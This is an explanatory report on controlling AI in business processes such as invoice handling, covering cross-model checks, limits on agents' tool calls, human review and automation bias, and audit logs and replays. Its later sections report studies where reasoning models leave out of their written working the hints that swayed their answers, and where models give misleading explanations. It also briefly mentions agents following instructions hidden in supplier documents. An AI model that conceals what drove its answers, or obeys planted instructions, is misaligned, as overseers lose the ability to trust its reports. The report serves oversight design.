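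In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, two models extracted 384 fields from medical studies, a task closer to invoice processing than answering multiple-choice questions is. Both models were wrong on 15 fields. GPT-5.2 alone was wrong on nine more and Gemini 3 Pro alone on five more, leaving aside partly correct answers. If GPT-5.2's 24 errors and Gemini 3 Pro's 20 had been independent, they would have overlapped on about one field (24 × 20 ÷ 384 = 1.25). The sample covers only eight studies, but the difference between the one shared error expected and the 15 observed is too large to dismiss.

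Results were more favourable in *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question*, where GPT-5.4 and a second model gave the same answer to 694 of 1,053 questions, and all 694 answers were right. Agreement was excellent evidence of correctness in that test, but a person would have had to settle the remaining third. Disagreement also does not always mean there is an error. When four models extracted details of clinical trials in *From API to Action*, they matched on only 48.6% of the most complex fields, mostly because they worded the same answer differently.

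A model that judges an answer it has been shown may do worse than one that works independently. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models judge answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. If the filter company's checker accepted errors at that rate, it would stop 580 of the 2,000 errors instead of 1,600.

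Hiding the first answer and asking the same model to solve the problem again didn't fix this, because the model repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Asking about a visible detail that would distinguish two rival answers worked better. It exposed 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. An invoice checker could similarly ask what is printed next to "payment terms" instead of whether "no discount" is correct.

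A second check by a different model seems to help if that model is good enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a language model had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than a same-model review. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models. Song's records of the same-model reviews lack the model's original output, which weakens the comparison.

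Shared errors matter even more when a model replaces the answer key. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If the filter company let a model grade its document reader, the measured error rate would leave out the misreadings they shared. A company should therefore test a checker on the reader's real errors, which people have to find by reading invoices, and count how many the checker misses.

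### Checks on an agent's actions

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which names a function in another system and supplies its arguments. For example, a call might name "pay" and supply an invoice number, an amount and a bank account. If the application carries out the call immediately, a wrong account number can send money to the wrong place before anyone sees the call.

Argument validation compares each argument with the company's records before the call runs. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested how much this matters by having four models turn 300 restaurant orders into instructions for an ordering system. With an enforced schema, every model always produced valid orders, but the best model's orders were exactly right in 81.3% of cases. That model never accepted an order it should have refused or queried, while the weakest accepted such orders in 41.7% of cases. One model accepted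 an order of satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

Checking orders against the menu would catch some of these mistakes. One model added pineapple to a burger, although the restaurant didn't offer it, and a simple lookup would have rejected that order. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, the model ordered avocado on both. The lookup would accept this order because the menu allows it. An allergy check has a similar weakness if it relies on the model to record the allergy.

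Li recommends that software "fail closed", meaning that if a check fails, the order doesn't go through and the customer gets a question. For safety-critical details, the software shouldn't try to repair the order itself. The menu had only seven items, so the error rates are weak evidence about real restaurants, but the same strengths and limits apply to checks on payments. Software can confirm that an invoice exists, is unpaid and matches the amount in the call, but it can't tell from those records that the manager meant a different invoice.

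Spending and scope limits restrict the damage from bad calls that pass validation, whether the agent misread something or followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's document. A scope limit might let the agent pay approved suppliers but not add new ones. Spending limits should apply to totals as well as single payments, because an agent stuck in a loop could make hundreds of $1,200 payments without reaching a $5,000 per-payment limit.

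Even a daily limit catches only large errors. The filter company pays about 4,760 invoices, worth about $5.7 million, on a normal working day. Its limit would have to be higher than that, so it would stop a runaway agent but not a few thousand dollars of wrong payments. All such limits belong in ordinary software that the agent can't change. COSO similarly advises companies to define posting authority by role and to keep the people who configure a system separate from those who review its work.

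Some steps, such as paying a new bank account, deleting records or emailing a customer, justify approval in advance because nobody can reliably undo them. The approver needs to see the exact action, including the amount and the destination. The software should then carry out only that action and request approval again if any detail changes. Requiring approval for everything would bring back the work the agent was supposed to remove, so companies have to choose which actions need it. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system sent an audit file to a junior employee because someone had tagged the staff's expertise incorrectly. The company added a second check, but only for high-risk files and those related to financial reporting law.

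For other actions, the company can rely on reversing mistakes afterward. An accountant can cancel a wrong ledger entry with an opposite one, but recovering a payment usually depends on the recipient or the bank. Companies can make more actions reversible by adding a delay. The filter company's agent could place payments in a file that the bank receives at five o'clock, so the company would have until then to remove a mistake. COSO suggests tracking how often people reverse or override automated postings. A sudden rise would be a useful warning, but the count includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

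## How well do human reviewers catch model errors?

Many of the checks in the filter company's application send invoices to a clerk, either because they score below the confidence threshold or because a second model has flagged them. Like any other control, human review has two error rates: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers let through, and the share of correct outputs that they change. Both depend on what the reviewer does with the invoice.

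### Redoing, checking and approving

A clerk could check the filter invoice, on which the document reader missed the 2% discount, in three ways. The clerk could type in the terms from the PDF without seeing the reader's answer, and software could then compare the two versions. The clerk could also see "no discount" on the screen beside the PDF and look for the terms on the page. Or the clerk could see only the extracted fields and press "approve". A clerk who sees only those fields might notice a $12,000 bill for 40 filters, but could not tell that a discount was missing.

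Doing the work again is the most reliable way to catch errors, at least for data entry. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors while entering 20 data sheets, then asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Students who entered the data a second time and compared the versions were slower but substantially more accurate than those who checked by eye or read the data aloud. Their errors came from making the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet. A different person should therefore settle any mismatch, with the original PDF open.

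People who retype data make mistakes too. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. They found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person entered the data and 0.14% when two people entered it independently. If errors are independent, a single typist would get at least one field wrong on about 2.9% of ten-field invoices, slightly worse than the 2% assumed for the document reader. Retyping still helps, because a clerk and a model should seldom make the same mistake in the same field. For inspection by eye, Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% from other disciplines.

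Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when its managers depend on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the posting using only the AI output, the company is relying on the AI, even though a person signed off. The company isn't relying on the AI if it only suggests matches and the person responsible for the control re-performs the match on all or some of the items and documents the review. COSO permits reliance but then expects stronger evidence, including a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version.

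This test is sensible because it depends on what the person did, but it is less convincing for samples. If a clerk re-performs 100 matches out of 100,000, the other 99,900 still depend on the AI, and the sample is evidence for them only to the extent that it can estimate their error rate. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), an article from the accounting firm Crowe, lists a reviewer's sign-off, re-performance or documented corroboration as audit evidence of human review. A sign-off alone is the weakest of these, since it looks the same whether or not the clerk opened the PDF.

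### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the experiment didn't measure how a real product performs.

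Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably larger.

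*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice processing, though its participants were not professionals. It showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, which they had to accept or reject. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of which emissions the rules counted. A discount in unfamiliar wording is more like this last kind of error, so clerks who are good at spotting wrong digits may still miss it.

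Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors, presumably because accepting a figure was less work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the other workers'. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did, so a company that recruits reviewers from among the tool's enthusiasts may catch fewer errors.

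Experts who form their own view first may be harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

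People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US Military Academy and in the general public on an identification task. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that aversion to AI does not protect against its errors. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. Participants often ignored the advice, even though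 most would have earned more by always following it, but they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

The goal is therefore for reviewers to reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, rather than to raise or lower their general trust in the AI. These professionals did not manage this even when they knew about the AI's bias. In interviews, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

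It is uncertain how far such results apply to everyday work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts performed tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies with clear evidence used online workers who had no stake in the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most controlled studies for using artificial checking tasks. But artificial tasks can also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be at work. In most of the experiments above, a large share of the advice was wrong, whereas a clerk who reviews every invoice would encounter an error in only one of 50, and people often miss errors when they are rare.

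### Conditions under which review helps

Review can improve results when the AI makes its answer easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The assistant cited the passages behind its answers. Across 204 paired comparisons, reviewers who used it were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. The study compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the assistant's errors reviewers caught.

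In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from the language model AMIE. They usually identified the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. But because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice.

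Experience also matters in accounting. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes research on transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, conducted with a company that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The more experienced accountants benefited most, possibly because they were better at stepping in when the software's confidence was low. According to Stanford GSB, junior staff were more likely to accept outputs that the software had flagged as uncertain. Flagging doubtful invoices may therefore help the filter company very little if its newest clerk reviews them.

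But adding a person doesn't always help. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

### What the filter company can afford to review

In the earlier example, the second model flags 6,500 invoices a month, of which 1,600 have errors, and misses another 400 with errors. Reviewing the flagged invoices at two minutes each takes about 217 hours a month, the work of one or two clerks. Reviewing all 100,000 invoices would take over 3,300 hours, or about 21 clerks working 160 hours each. The next table assumes that clerks wrongly change 2% of the correct invoices they see.

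| Invoices reviewed | Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Errors remaining | New errors made by clerks | Faulty invoices in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 6,500 flagged | 60% | 960 | 1,040 | 98 | 1,138 |
| 6,500 flagged | 80% | 1,280 | 720 | 98 | 818 |
| 6,500 flagged | 100% | 1,600 | 400 | 98 | 498 |
| All 100,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 1,960 | 2,360 |

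On these assumptions, reviewing every invoice costs 15 times as much as reviewing only the flagged ones and leaves the company with more errors than no review at all. The clerks correct 1,600 invoices but also review 98,000 correct ones, so full review adds more errors than it removes if they wrongly change more than about 1.6% of those. With more careful clerks, full review would reduce errors, so it is worth measuring wrong changes as well as missed errors.

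Reviewers can't correct errors in cases they never see, so oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food benefits, counting how many jurisdictions would reach a target. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, raising the share of real errors they corrected from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions reaching the target from 17 to 21. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, 24 jurisdictions reached it even with a 60% correction rate.

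Time per invoice also affects how many errors a clerk finds. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an item contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is one minute, a clerk who spends two minutes on an invoice finds 86% of errors, one who spends a minute finds 63%, and one who spends 30 seconds finds 39%. A manager who halves the time to clear a backlog would therefore save 108 hours a month and let through about 370 more of the 1,600 errors.

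Lijo's model also gives the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, κ ÷ (c − R). Here c is the loss from a missed error and R is the time needed to correct an error, both in minutes of work. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, a missed $24 discount is equivalent to 48 minutes of work. With κ at one minute and R at three, the threshold is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. The average invoice has a 2% chance of error, just below the threshold. A flagged invoice has a 25% chance, well above it, and the best time to spend checking it is κ × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.022), or about 2.4 minutes.

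A clerk who believed that flagged invoices were wrong only a tenth as often as they really are would stop checking after about six seconds, and would look very productive while missing nine errors in ten. Lijo tested this prediction only on an AI reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it did much less checking, and the share of briefs with an uncaught error rose from zero to 22.5%. The formula also assumes that each item has at most one error and that reviewers make no wrong changes, so it is better for comparing policies than for setting a timetable.

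### Testing the reviewers

The company can estimate how many errors clerks catch by putting invoices with known errors into the queue and counting how many the clerks correct. It removes the rest before payment. If the clerks catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The company should also add correct invoices, because a clerk who rejects everything would otherwise appear to catch every error.

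Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made up of swapped digits would not show the filter company whether its clerks catch missed discounts. The company would do better to reuse the document reader's real past errors, in roughly their real proportions. Planting many errors may also make clerks more alert than they are in an ordinary week.

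A blind second review measures the errors clerks miss in normal work. A second person takes a random sample of approved invoices and reads the PDFs without seeing the model's answer or the first clerk's decision. Hiding both is essential. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced them all. The second reader also makes mistakes, perhaps on 2.9% of invoices if they retype ten fields, so someone has to check each disagreement against the PDF before counting it as the first clerk's error.

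Override rates are easier to collect because the application already records them, but they are hard to interpret. A perfect clerk would change 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged invoices, or about 25%, but so would a clerk who caught only 800 of the errors and wrongly changed 800 correct invoices. A low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is reading the invoices. Trends are more informative than a single average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, which an average over the whole period would not show.

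Time per item is useful mainly for spotting reviews too short to be genuine. A clerk who approves an invoice after three seconds can't have compared ten fields with a PDF. Among longer reviews, time is a poor guide to quality. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjustment for other factors, more time was associated with higher accuracy, but also with more wrong rejections. If managers reward clerks for spending a particular time on each invoice, clerks can also leave it open for that long without reading it.

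### Does required review mostly shift blame?

A company could run these tests, learn that its clerks miss most errors, and keep the review anyway because it wants someone to answer for each payment. The main objection to requiring human review, including where the law demands it, is that the reviewer takes responsibility for a decision they had no real chance to correct. This objection is strongest when the error is an omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, observes that a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the AI invented it, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent that the AI missed. The only way to find the omission is to do the research again, so reviewing the draft cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

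Forcing reviewers to check more doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. Cognitive forcing makes reviewers engage with a case before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by recording their own answer first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

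*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a machine-learning model additional information, it predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were also free to override the algorithm, so discretion alone doesn't explain the difference.

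Similarly, a clerk at the filter company may know that a supplier always offers a discount, or can open the contract or call to ask. To use that knowledge, the clerk needs time and the authority to stop a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should train on cases known to be wrong, and that overriding the system should not hurt their careers where the employer measures throughput. The objection holds for Australia's aged-care assessors, who had the clinical knowledge but couldn't change the result, and for a clerk who sees only the model's answer and an "approve" button. It is much weaker where the clerk has the contract, two minutes and permission to refuse, and where tests with real past errors show that the clerk catches most of them.

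## What must a log record for a decision to be reconstructed?

Working out whether the document reader or a clerk missed a discount, often weeks later, requires knowing what the reader returned and what the clerk saw. Suppose the filter company's controller asks in December why the company is about to pay $1,200 for 40 air filters when the supplier offered 2% off for early payment. The audit log should let the controller find out what happened, whether the company could reproduce the decision, and whether the decision was right.

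To answer the first question, the log must include the facts of the event, such as the reader's answer, the checks and the payment. For the second, it must include everything that went into the answer, including the page, the model and its instructions. For the third, it must include a fact from outside the system, here the terms printed on the invoice. An application can record the first two by itself when it makes the decision, but a person usually has to add the third later.

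Official lists of fields cover the first two questions best. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, lists 19 attributes that a record can hold, including an identifier, the model version and configuration, the inputs and their source, the outputs, and links to other records. The list includes quality metrics such as accuracy, but no separate entry for the correct answer in an individual case. In the agency's example of a system that delivers insulin, the record does include blood glucose after each dose, so a doctor can see whether the dose worked. In its example of a system for promoting employees, the record ends with the decision and its justification.

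A draft international standard on AI logging focuses largely on faults that software can detect. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, logs under the draft should include error codes, messages, severity levels and recovery steps. These help when a program crashes, but a model that misreads a discount produces no error code.

### A complete record for one invoice

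The table shows a full record for the filter invoice, with invented details. It assumes that a language model on a vendor's computers reads the invoice. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer without that field.

| Field | Entry for the filter invoice | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier and time | 88213, November 9, 2026, 10:42:07 | Which of the month's 100,000 decisions do the other entries belong to? |
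| Input as the model received it | Stored copy of the page image, with its checksum | Was the discount line legible, or did the scan cut it off? |
| Model and configuration version | Application requested "reader-3", "reader-3.2" answered, temperature 0 | Did the vendor's latest release cause the error? |
| Prompt | Version 14, full text | Did a change in wording cause it? |
| Retrieved documents | Accounting policy, version 7, stored copy | Did the reader use an outdated policy to choose the account? |
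| Raw output and score | Total $1,200, "no discount", maintenance supplies, score 0.97 | Did the model misread the page, or did later software drop the terms? |
| Checks passed or failed | Required fields, approved supplier, duplicates and three-way match all passed | Did the checks run? |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 | Why did the application not send the invoice to a clerk? |
| Reviewer and change made | No review | Did a clerk miss the error, or never see the invoice? |
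| Action taken | Posted $1,200, scheduled payment of $1,200 for December 9 | What did the error cost, and can the company still stop the payment? |
| True outcome, added later | 2% within ten days, found by a second reader on December 2, loss of $24 | Was the decision right? |

With this record, the controller can compare the stored image, the raw output and the posted entry to tell a model error from a software bug or bad data. The stored image must be the one sent to the model, because the application may shrink or crop a PDF first and make a legible original illegible. The threshold must be the one in force at 10:42 on November 9, since a manager may have changed it afterwards.

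ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives a similar example, in which an auditor traces a misclassified transaction to version 4.2 of a model, the cut-off date of its training data and the input it received. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags logs that lack these links between input, output and system version, as well as logs that cover only a sample of events. A sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but a company that keeps one record in ten will have no record of nine out of ten disputed invoices.

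Default settings can leave out the most important fields. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the OpenTelemetry open standard for recording what software does, defines common names for the details of a model call. It advises logging tools not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. A company that kept this default could see from its logs that the model ran at 10:42 and how much text it processed, but not what was on the invoice or what the model answered.

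For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content outside the log, under separate access rules, and logging a reference to it. If an average PDF takes 200 kilobytes, the filter company's invoices fill about 20 gigabytes a month, so the cost of storage is a weak reason to discard them, and confidentiality is a better one. An insurer that removes patients' names before storing a claim can no longer rerun the model on the exact input. Some systems, such as *Traccia* (2026), store checksums of the input and output. A checksum can show that a surviving PDF is the original, but it can't be used to recreate a lost page.

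The true outcome is the hardest field to fill, and some outcomes are more likely to be missing than others. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but never whether those it refused would have. At the filter company, a supplier is quick to report an underpayment but has little reason to mention a discount the company missed. The log should therefore also record who established the outcome and how, so that an analyst can separate errors found in a random check from errors found because somebody complained.

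### Why a replay may give a different answer

Replay means running a logged decision again from its record to see whether it gives the same output. It works well for written rules and most scoring models, provided the organisation keeps the program and the inputs. It can also work for language models. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) put 1,264 unchanged questions to small open models a second time and got the same choice every time. But Rastogi used fixed versions of the models and turned off random sampling, and a company that uses a hosted model may not be able to keep its version fixed.

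Even if the log identifies the model as "reader-3.2", the company can't rerun it if the vendor has withdrawn it. A vendor can also serve a different model under the same name. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that responded, but the second field helps only if the vendor reports it accurately.

Source documents also change. OpenTelemetry's format for retrieved documents includes at least an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If an accountant rewrites the accounting policy next month, the identifier will lead to the new text, and the replay will use instructions that didn't exist when the model made its decision. Storing a copy of the retrieved text avoids this.

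Random choice is another cause. The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each next piece of text, or token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Some vendors also accept a seed, a number that sets the starting point for the random draws, but OpenTelemetry says only that reusing a seed makes the same result "more likely".

Replaying a request can produce a different output even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) describes sending the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

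The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then follows from a different token.

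In the Feynman test, the first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 texts. Then 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A customer can't log the cause of such a difference, because it depends on other customers' traffic.

Thinking Machines removed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same at every batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs its own model might accept that slowdown for decisions it expects to defend in court, but a company that uses a hosted model can do this only if the vendor offers it. A different chip or software version can still change the result, so the log must also record both to allow an exact replay.

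### What many replays can show

A hundred replays can be informative, even though one failed replay proves little. The comparison should cover the extracted fields rather than the whole text, since differences in wording often don't matter. For example, if one replay says Feynman was born in Queens and another says New York City, neither is wrong, because Queens is part of New York City.

Suppose the company replays the filter invoice 100 times. If the reader returns "no discount" every time, it misreads this page systematically, and the company should look for other invoices with the same layout. If it returns "no discount" only eight times, the logged error was occasional, and reading each invoice several times would catch most errors of that kind.

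Replays may also never reproduce the logged answer. If the answer has probability p on each replay, the chance that it never appears in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, that is about 5%. So if an answer doesn't recur in 100 replays, either it was quite rare or something has changed since, such as the model, a document or the record itself.

Replaying a decision with one deliberate change can reveal what caused it. The company could restore the previous prompt, keep everything else the same and run the invoice another 100 times. If "no discount" falls from 95 answers to 10, the new prompt almost certainly contributed to the error. Such tests are best run soon after a problem appears, while the vendor still offers the model.

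None of this shows whether an answer is right, so someone still has to read the page.

### Why a model's reasons are not a record of causes

A language model can also explain its answer, for instance by writing that the invoice lists no early-payment terms. The model generates this explanation as more text, which may not describe what determined the answer, so a log that records it as the reason for the decision may be wrong.

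Researchers test whether a model's written working reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another model judge whether the written working acknowledged it.

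There were 10,276 such switches across 41,832 runs, and the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for a claim that the model had already given this answer in an earlier conversation. That is worrying for business use, because an application may well show a model how it previously coded a supplier's invoices.

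These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same working raised the overall figure to 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while Anthropic researchers had reported 39% in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria differed, but the hosted model may also have changed between the two studies. An auditor replaying a decision faces the same difficulty.

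Where a vendor supplies the model's working, the company should also store it, in a separate field from the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of these experiments, searched the working and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the working mentioned the hint and the answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did. Keyword searches are crude, but a log that kept only the final answer would lose much of what the model had written about the hint.

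A model that doesn't mention a hint in its written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding the hint's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still carry its effect to the answer, and that the hint is more likely to appear at least once when researchers sample the reasoning several times. These findings don't help an auditor much, because the log normally contains only one sample and the auditor needs the influence stated in words.

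Stated reasons do contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without and then with the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

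gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% achieves a third of the possible improvement, so it scores 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, explaining that it should avoid "taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved to hit the men. The models are older than those in use in late 2026, though the study found no clear trend towards better explanations among larger commercial models.

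A reason is most useful when it makes a claim that software can check. In Rastogi's tests, the models' stated reason for rejecting an option was often that its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death. About 32% of the reasons that named a specific fact were wrong, because the description did contain it. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and ran the model again. In one group of tests, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but tests with other models didn't confirm this. If the invoice reader's output states that a page lists no payment terms, a search for the word "terms" may quickly refute it. The company should log stated reasons as leads to check, labelled as model output.

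Feature-attribution scores need similar caution. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain one prediction of a scoring model by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. A lender might log that low income contributed most to a refusal, but that score describes the simpler model, and, as Rastogi notes, different methods can disagree about the same scoring model. A related method gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as $5,000 more income. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that the natural reading of such a statement can be false for a complex model. An applicant would assume that $10,000 more also leads to approval, but it might not. Most scoring models give the same output when rerun on the same input, so the lender can rerun the application with $10,000 more income and log the result.

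### Linked traces for agents

A single model call needs only one record, but an agent that settles a supplier's account may retrieve the contract, use a model to identify which invoices are due, call the payment system and then email the supplier. If each system keeps its own log, nobody can tell which contract led to which payment.

A trace gives all the steps of one task a shared identifier. Each step has its own record, called a span, with its start and end times and a pointer to the step that triggered it. An auditor can then follow a payment back through the tool call and the model's answer to the original request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the conversation, the data source, and the agent's name, identifier and version.

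For a tool call, OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name, but its arguments and result are optional. A default trace could therefore show that the agent called "pay" but not the amount or the bank account. Companies should record arguments and results for any tool that moves money or changes a record.

The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them as in development, and had made no official release by August 21. Field names may change, so a company that keeps logs for years should record which version of the conventions it used.

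The more steps a task has, the more likely its log is to have a gap. If a task has eight steps and each step's record has a 2% chance of going missing, independently of the others, about 15% of such tasks will have a gap (1 − 0.98⁸). When several agents share a task, no single log may contain the whole decision, a problem that *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls decision diffusion. The paper suggests a common protocol for tracing work between agents but leaves the formal specification to future work. The EU's AI Act gives little guidance on this because, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) observes, it treats a model and its tools as one system and has no concept of a step in an execution trace.

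### Recording what people did

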